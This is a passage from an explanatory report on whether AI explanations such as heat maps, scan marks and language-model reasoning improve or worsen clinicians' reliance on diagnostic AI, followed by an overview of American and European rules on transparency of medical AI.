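The standard model improved clinicians' accuracy a little, and the biased model reduced it by about four times as much. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps might have made matters slightly worse, had no effect, or undone more than half of the harm. The trial rules out the possibility that they undid all of it, since accuracy stayed well below the baseline even with heat maps. Their apparent 1.5-point benefit with the standard model is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals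 with and without heat maps overlap considerably.

Many heat maps misdescribe the model, but in this case the map exposed the fault. A clinician who knew what it meant could have seen that the model was relying on bones instead of lungs. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Many may have thought the colours roughly marked the chest, or not known that a highlighted collarbone was a reason to distrust the prediction. They also saw only three predictions from the biased model, whereas an auditor could compare hundreds and notice that the patients it labelled as having pneumonia were all old.

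### Right advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also lose accuracy by overruling a model that is right. Yesil's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (October 2026) reported on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had described the same experiment in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024). They asked 50 radiologists and 75 less expert readers (other physicians and medical trainees) to look for bleeding on 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was correct on about 80% of the scans.

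Under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance, and it tended to occur when readers were very uncertain. Marking the scan reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Such marks may work better than a heat map because a reader can check the marked spot for blood without knowing how the network reached its diagnosis.

Yesil reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with reading the scan unaided. For a reader who is right 75% of the time unaided, this would mean a rise to about 85%. The advice itself gave readers the right answer, so part of the gain would have occurred without the marks.

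The greater harm from under-reliance is also partly a result of the study's design. Each reader saw 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, and so had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A reader who rejected 15% of the right predictions and accepted half of the wrong ones would make six errors from under-reliance and five from over-reliance. Over-reliance could be the bigger problem in a hospital whose model is less accurate, or whose patients are unlike those the model was trained on.

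Some explanations have no effect on decisions. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed after seeing a heat map, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise wrong. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during routine work in the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Only four studies in the review, including this one, tested explanations in real or nearly real care. Another of the four, at three hospitals, found a significant improvement in diagnosis.

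### Advice from language models

A written argument might persuade doctors more than a heat map does, which could improve or worsen their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

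Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. This gap appeared despite training, free choice and more than 12 minutes per case. The wrong recommendations may have misled some physicians, while others may only have missed the help that a correct one would have given. The trial can't separate these effects because no group worked without AI. It also didn't vary the explanations, so it can't show whether written reasons made the errors more convincing.

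Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the explanations given with AI advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

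The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that received a plain diagnosis. However, GPT-4's diagnosis was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). When the researchers kept only cases in which the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removed cases in which the AI made the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

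Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. With the list of five diagnoses, they gave the wrong diagnosis at the top in 80.0%. GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format, so these rates are only roughly comparable. If the reasoning helped, it probably did so mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

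Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease with a different result. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public a prediction alone, similar images, a heat map or an explanation from a language model. The physicians mostly resisted wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. Members of the public trusted the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, found vague ones more convincing, and became more confident in their wrong answers. Expertise may not account for the whole difference between the groups, because the physicians listed possible skin diseases while the public only judged whether a mole was cancerous.

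### Why an explanation can replace a check

Orson Xu, the skin study's lead author, thinks it matters whether someone makes a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's explanation. A physician who already has a diagnosis in mind can compare it with the AI's reasons, but someone without one uses those reasons to form an opinion and then has nothing independent to compare them with. In the skin study, people deferred to the AI more when they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis.

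An explanation can also make clinicians feel that they have verified an alert when they have verified only its inputs. If the AI lists a fast heart rate and a fever as reasons for sepsis, a nurse may confirm that both are in the record and feel that the alert is sound. To find out whether the patient has sepsis, the nurse would have to look for another cause of the fever, which the list does not prompt anyone to do.

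Ud Din and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this account, although both fell outside their main analysis. In one, eye tracking showed that physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In the other, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. More detail can even reduce accuracy, as it did when 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and did worse than with the simplest AI output.

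Clinicians can check AI advice against their own expertise, but this only partly protects them from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

| Reader's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
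|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Hospital staff would have a similar experience if a new system happened to do well in its first week.

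Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain from correct advice. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study of X-ray reading by Gaube and others, in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Gaube's team expected doctors in internal and emergency medicine to benefit most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

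Experts also seem to use explanations differently from less experienced clinicians. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time and which features contributed, and it gives a recommendation written by a language model. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more and used it to challenge the system. Junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used it to organise their own analysis.

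AICare made the clinicians more confident and reduced their mental workload, while their accuracy stayed about the same. More confidence is a doubtful benefit if accuracy doesn't improve, since a confident clinician may be less likely to consult a colleague. A lighter workload could still be useful on a busy ward. The study tested the whole system, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the explanations and how much from the predictions.

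Clinicians also differ in how they respond to explanations, and not only by seniority. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a prototype model that estimates fetal age from ultrasound images. They emphasise how much clinicians varied in trust, reliance and performance. Explanations can therefore improve average performance while making some clinicians perform worse.

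Time pressure probably encourages people to accept explanations unchecked, because checking takes time. In the head-scan trial, correct advice with marks did not significantly shorten reading, and Kraft and colleagues found that explanations made the work slower. These findings are only indirect evidence. A direct test would give one group of clinicians less time than another. The trial in Pakistan does show that physicians can over-rely on AI without being rushed.

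### Asking for a judgement first

If an explanation stops people from forming their own view, a simple remedy is to make them record a diagnosis before they see the advice. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which people often followed wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think, a design known as cognitive forcing.

An AI's wrong prediction can mislead people even when they judge the case themselves first. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment on skin cancer in which participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction. Their first answers were right in 397 of 750 cases (53%). After they saw the prediction, accuracy rose on every case the AI had got right and fell on every case it had got wrong. On two of the three cases the AI got wrong, more than half of the participants had been right at first, but some of them then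 abandoned their correct answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a reason for such results. It reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that compared people who made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation with people who saw it from the start. Deciding first can bring people's overall reliance closer to the best level, but it does not necessarily help them recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong. In terms of the formula above, it may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

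Kraft and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a first judgement and an explanation may work better together. Eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, on overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. They worked alone, with an AI's markings, or with the markings plus explanations. Some had the AI's help from the start, while others used it to review their own finished markings. (The researchers call the explained version "white box", but it was the same opaque network with post hoc explanations and confidence scores.)

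When the professionals used the AI for a final review, explanations improved their performance on individual arousals by about 30% compared with the AI's markings alone. The review took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes. Eight people are too few for the results to be conclusive. The main comparison also used the same clinical standard that had trained the AI, so people who agreed with the AI more would tend to score better even if their judgement had not improved.

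### Telling clinicians where the model fails

A clinician who knows that a model is right 85% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about a particular patient. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance in a study with 272 participants. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, which is the usual practice, did not improve them.

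In a hospital, such a display might show that the model was right about only 11 of the last 20 patients over 80 with heart failure. The clinician would then know when to be suspicious of the model without being given an explanation of it. The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better, whereas many studies of explanations have found the reverse. The study's summary does not identify the participants as clinicians, so doctors may respond differently.

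Faults in the underlying patient records also affect the display. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as a sign of low risk would show excellent accuracy on similar patients, because most of them survived after intensive treatment. That accuracy would reassure a doctor who wanted to send an asthma patient home. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar, and there may be too few earlier cases with rare combinations of characteristics to be informative.

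*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested case-specific warnings on 72 physicians with AI training. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

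The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. Gurney and colleagues' result suggests it was the traffic light. The trial may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers planted the errors and other models could probably detect them. A language model's own errors may be harder for similar models to detect, since Bolla and colleagues found that different models often give the same answer.

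Other designs give clinicians reasons to disagree. Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" format that presents evidence for and against a diagnosis. Among ten clinicians, it improved accuracy and how well trust matched performance. In another study, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the only two studies in the review with clearly positive results for safety, and both were small.

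Showing people an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the skin cancer experiment adjusted their reliance better when they saw the AI's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this". In their own study, Rollwagen and colleagues tested software that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need. Shift planners often misread the ranges around the forecasts, and seeing the ranges made them less confident in their decisions. The planners liked the explanations of the software's advice, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice.

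### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the proportion of wrong advice, which differs greatly between studies. The table compares five of them.

| Study | Participants | Wrong or biased advice | Comparison with unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour's trial, described by the University of Michigan | 457 | Half came from a biased model | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | 125 | 20% | Yes |
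| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 | 20% to 35%, depending on the format | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues | 39 | None planted | No |
| Wagner and Schlippe | 33 | 50% | Yes |

An explanation that makes people agree with the advice more often will look helpful in Gaube and colleagues' design and harmful in a trial where most of the advice is wrong. Without a group that sees the advice but no explanation, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the advice itself. In the study of neurosurgeons, for example, 5.2 of the 6 points gained in accuracy came before anyone saw a heat map.

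The word "explanation" also covers very different things. A mark on a visible bleed lets a radiologist verify the diagnosis, while a heat map shows roughly which parts of an image influenced a network's output. Kraft and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Prinster and others in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with comparisons to typical examples, though they were largely unaware of the influence on them. Ud Din and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that explanations based on examples are more promising than heat maps. Their strongest evidence is a study of 118 people that found counterfactual images better than LIME and another kind of heat map. But as they acknowledge, the participants were not experts, and the study mainly measured understanding, trust and satisfaction.

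Small samples also make the findings harder to interpret. In the imaging review, 33 of 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias. With so few people, one unusually trusting doctor can change the result. Many larger experiments outside medicine recruit members of the public online, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that studies of such participants reveal only general patterns in how people use AI advice, and the skin study shows how differently the public and physicians can behave.

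Even trials with clinicians rarely resemble work on a ward. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on language models comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already decided which facts are relevant. Participants can't check doubtful advice in the obvious ways, by examining the patient again, ordering another test or asking a colleague, and they face no consequences for a mistake. These differences could make over-reliance look worse or better than it is in practice.

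Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to trust a model, stop reading its explanations, or lose some of their own skill. They also found no measurements of what happened to patients.

A more realistic trial would be hard to run because good models are seldom wrong. If a model errs in 5% of cases, a doctor who reads 40 cases will see about two errors, too few to measure that doctor's over-reliance. Researchers can add errors, as most of these trials did, but participants may then notice that the AI is unreliable and become more careful than they would be at work. Researchers could instead recruit many more clinicians or follow them for months. They would then report separately how often clinicians accepted right and wrong advice, with and without an explanation.

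## What regulators require clinicians and auditors to be shown

Lawmakers wrote the rules on medical AI before trials had settled whether explanations help. Such rules can require an explanation of a single output, a description of the model, or evidence that the model works. American and European law mostly require descriptions and evidence, and neither gives a nurse a general right to know why a model raised an alert.

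### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heart monitor.
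2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes models that read X-rays or mammograms, however good their explanations are. The fourth makes understanding a legal test. In the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes in full, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The description should include the results of validation studies and enough detail about the data for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should also point out anything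 that might weaken the recommendation, such as a missing value.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. It fails this test, so the FDA treats it as a device. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and gave doctors a summary of its performance, but they did not adequately disclose the inputs or show that the training and validation data were independent. They also gave doctors no way to learn which key variables had influenced a recommendation.

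The objection about key variables comes close to requiring a local explanation. But the FDA applies the same standard to simple and complex software, and does not ask developers to use an interpretable model or measure an explanation's fidelity. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in another way.

The FDA considers no explanation sufficient when a decision is urgent. It argues that a hurried clinician has no time to review the basis for an automated suggestion, and it cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on such suggestions. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a medical device. Software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report to decide whether a stroke patient needs a particular drug is also a device, even if the score is readable.

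Earlier guidance dealt with urgency under the third condition, and the revised guidance moves it to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that this leaves the overall approach unchanged, and that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as "time critical". The examples in the guidance give some idea. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if it uses accepted clinical data and a doctor reviews the result. A model that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care, remains a device.

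### What the FDA asks of a device

A device's developer generally has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared the early warning score eCARTv5 partly on the basis of its test results, even though the score is opaque.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations and, when available, its logic. They also ask developers to consider who needs the information and when, so a warning might appear on the screen when it is needed instead of in a manual. The principles are advisory, and the words "when available" allow for opaque models.

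The FDA's more detailed guidance on AI devices, which covers their management from design to use, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The FDA therefore has no settled standard for whether the reasons a language model writes out must be faithful.

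Updating a model can make earlier evidence about it obsolete. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its 2024 guidance on these plans, the FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company wants to retrain its sepsis model every year with the same inputs. Its plan might require each new version to match the old one's sensitivity on recent patients, overall and in each age group, without raising more false alarms. Under the plan, the company can release a version without a new application only if it passes these tests. Extending the model to children would need a new application unless the plan covered it. The hospital should ask for the test results with each release and repeat its own audit.

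### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools in electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these tools as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Developers of certified software did not have to offer such tools, but if they did, they had to disclose descriptive information about them, called "source attributes".

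There are 31 of these attributes. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they include the developer, the source of funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The software had to give users access to a plain-language description, directly or through a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label. The disclosure describes the model in general but does not explain any one patient's score.

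ONC has repealed this requirement in a rule called HTI-5. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and most of it takes effect on 28 December, so the duty to disclose source attributes remains in force until then. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools.

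Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters pointed out that the descriptions were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

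The commenters have the better argument. Evidence that nurses don't read a description is a reason to stop showing it to nurses, but an auditor still needs to know which patients the training data covered. ONC's reference to the FDA is only partly reassuring, because many decision-support tools are exempt from FDA review. To keep the exemption, developers must let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, but the FDA does not check this before the tools are sold.

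### The European AI Act

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires the supplier of a sepsis model to provide clinical evidence and instructions for use that cover the model's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. A sepsis model would almost certainly need this assessment.

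Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of patients and the data used to train and test it. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article does not require every model to explain each prediction.

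Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and ignore or override it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also has an equivalent of the American change control plan. The supplier can make changes without a new assessment if it specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

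Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by an individual decision the right to have the organisation that made it explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems on a separate list in Annex III of the Act, which includes software for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A patient on an ordinary ward would therefore probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a sepsis alert.

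The 2024 text of the Act applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to August 2028 at the latest for devices, and to December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. A month later it proposed that most of the duties should not apply directly to medical devices. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the supplier of a sepsis device in December 2026. Suppliers can find the final dates in the current consolidated text.

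### A patient's right under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An introductory recital also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether people could demand reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system.

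The Court of Justice has since given two answers. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A hospital therefore can't assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because a human approves the final step. A nurse who examines the patient before acting on an alert is probably making their own decision. A hospital that automatically refused intensive care beds to patients with low scores would find it much harder to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply.

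In February 2025 the Court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

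This settles much of the dispute in favour of people who want reasons, but only for decisions that the GDPR defines as automated. The right belongs to the patient, not to the nurse or the auditor.

### One sepsis model in two hospitals

Suppose a company sells the same opaque sepsis model to hospitals in Ohio and Belgium, and both use it to alert ward nurses. The table shows what the law requires the company to provide.

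| Rule | Status in December 2026 | For the nurse | For the hospital's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | In force | Intended use, directions and warnings | The same labelling, plus any public summary of the FDA's review |
| American source attributes | In force until 28 December, if the tool comes with certified record software | A plain-language description | The same 31 attributes, including data, validation and plans for monitoring |
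| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Instructions covering purpose, performance and risks | The same instructions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not yet binding on devices | Help to interpret the output, and a way to override it | Accuracy, known risks, instructions for reading the system's logs and, where appropriate, training data and results by patient group |

None of these rules guarantees the nurse a list of the factors behind one alert. The hospital may need such a list if a Belgian patient asks for an explanation under the GDPR, but only if the alert counts as an automated decision.

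Auditors are not much better off. The FDA and the European assessment bodies can examine detailed technical files, but the hospital has no general right to see them and will usually get what it needs for an audit only by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that American hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every update. Both hospitals could also require a test copy of the model for their auditors to experiment on.

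### Explanations that satisfy a rule but do not help

A company could meet a duty to explain by adding three "main factors" to each recommendation, using whichever post hoc method gives the most plausible list. The list might not match the model's calculation or help clinicians reject wrong advice. The American exemption gives companies another reason to add such a list to software for non-urgent decisions, because software whose recommendations look easy to check may avoid FDA review.

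The FDA does not accept explanations as a safeguard for urgent alerts, and it advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the user. The guidance transcribed by Innolitics adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Such a test could show that clinicians find and understand that basis. To show that it helps them reject wrong advice, the developer would have to include wrong advice in the test, which the guidance does not ask for.

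The AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring human oversight, but a nurse can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong alert. The Court of Justice rules out explanations that people can't understand, but a patient can understand an explanation and still not know whether the alert was right. For example, a hospital could truthfully tell the patient that a heart rate ten beats lower would have prevented the alert.
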